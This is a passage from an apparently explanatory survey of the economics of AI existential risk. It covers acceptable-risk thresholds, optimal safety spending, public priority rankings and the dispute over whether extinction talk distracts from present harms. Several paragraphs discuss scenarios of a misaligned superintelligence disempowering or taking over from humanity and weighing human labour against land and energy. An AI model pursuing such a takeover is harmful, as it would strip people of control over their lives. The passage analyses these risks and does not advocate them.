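The 0.28% limit is low because, in the model, people are already almost as satisfied as wealth can make them. The figures in Growiec and Prettner's tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, subsistence would be one dollar a year. If people consume 100 times the minimum, which seems more realistic, the same equations give an acceptable risk of about 6%. This is close to Jones's 4.9%, though his assumptions differ in other ways. A 6% risk is about 20 times the published limit, but still well below many AI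 researchers' estimates of p(doom).

The limit also depends on treating disempowerment as if everyone had died. Under Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions, the acceptable risk would double to 0.56% if a takeover left people with lives half as good as they would have had without the AI. If their lives were 90% as good, it would be 2.7%, about ten times the limit for a takeover that kills everyone.

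*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that studies like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives. A ruler who lives on taxes has a reason to keep taxpayers alive and productive, and an AI that benefited from human work could have a similar reason. That would protect people only while their work was worth more to the AI than the land and energy they used, and a sufficiently advanced AI might soon have better workers.

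Even an AI that cared about people would have to decide how to add up their welfare. Growiec and Prettner note that an AI maximising total welfare might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living, while one maximising average welfare might keep the population small through birth control or even killing. Whoever chose the AI's goals would then have to take a side in the disagreement about whether unborn people count.

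### What safety is worth to people alive now

Jones later asked how much a society that is going to build advanced AI should spend on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he deliberately gave future generations no weight. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the annual output per person of about $85,000.

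The amount to spend also depends on how much spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending could eliminate at most half of that risk. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of national output every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of output to limit deaths from Covid-19, a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it threatened.

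He then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was small or money could do little to reduce it. Giving modest weight to future generations raised the best amount in the main example from 15.8% to 29.5%.

Growiec and Prettner get even larger figures from a harder case. Under logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in their example grows by 30% a year, so even with this cut, people would regain their original level in about seven years.

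These results weaken the claim that only a belief in the importance of distant generations can justify spending heavily on AI safety. Jones points out that the same method applies to asteroids and climate change, so the results do not show that AI deserves more money than other dangers. For nuclear war, the method would also have to include the many possible wars that would kill many people without ending the species, because someone who counts only present lives has as much reason to avoid dying in one of those as in an extinction.

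### Rankings in public

In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people, including leading AI researchers and company heads, signed a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not rank the three dangers or give probabilities, and it left out climate change. It made AI seem comparable to two threats that governments already took seriously.

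The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists instead combines the dangers in its Doomsday Clock, which began in 1947 as a warning about nuclear weapons. The time left before midnight represents how close the Bulletin's experts think the world is to a man-made catastrophe. In January 2026 they moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been, and cited nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. A single time cannot show which of these is getting worse fastest, and it is not a probability. The clock also does not distinguish between a war that a billion people survive and one that kills everyone.

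Critics object that extinction rankings make other terrible harms look minor. The philosopher Émile Torres has argued since 2021 that giving enormous weight to future people can lead to neglect of climate change, because even a climate disaster that killed a great many people might not prevent vast numbers from living later. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that research on existential risk relied too much on one contested set of values, held by a small and unrepresentative group. In his work on climate, Kemp also argues that judging each danger by what it could do alone hides its contribution to the others.

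A rough calculation supports part of this objection. If every lesser catastrophe in the superforecasters' estimates killed a tenth of humanity, the expected toll by 2100 would be about 37 million deaths from nuclear weapons and 44 million from AI. Early deaths from fossil fuel pollution, at the 10 million a year that Kemp cites, would exceed either toll in less than five years. Many people who die from pollution are old and lose fewer years of life than the average war victim would. The tolls from nuclear weapons and AI would also be several times higher if the catastrophes were deadlier. Even so, someone who only wants to prevent as many deaths as possible could reasonably put clean air ahead of preventing any of the three routes to extinction.

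A related objection is that talking about human extinction from AI distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop discussing AI doomsday for this reason. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people could care about both kinds of risk and about the connections between them. He also thought the critics were ignoring how a risk of extinction should affect the way society divides its time and money.

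Brookings gave a more practical reason to deal with present harms first. In July 2025 it argued that there was still plenty of time to make superintelligence safe, because AI agents were far from matching even an ordinary technician at research. The premise about agents is no longer true, as AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies. Putting off work on the long-term danger is therefore much riskier than it seemed.

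Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

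This is good evidence that worrying about one danger need not make people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about governments and charities, which have limited money and staff. A minister might still worry about discrimination by AI but assign the only available team to work on extinction risk. A few headlines in an experiment may also have less effect than years of news coverage.

The public does not seem to put preventing extinction ahead of all other priorities. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight social priorities. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet in another survey, where people considered extinction risk on its own, 63% agreed that reducing this risk should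 be society's very highest priority.

People gave human extinction a low priority even though they thought it was possible. The median American put the chance this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. Coleman and colleagues then asked some Americans the same question about the threshold for losing a city of a million people before asking them about extinction. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how people divided resources between preventing extinction and addressing current problems.

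The median American in these surveys thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction, more than five times what people thought it already spent. Jones's simulations gave a slightly lower figure, 8.1% of output, for AI alone. People may not have considered what such spending would replace, but their answers suggest they can rank hospitals and schools above preventing extinction and still want far more done to prevent it.
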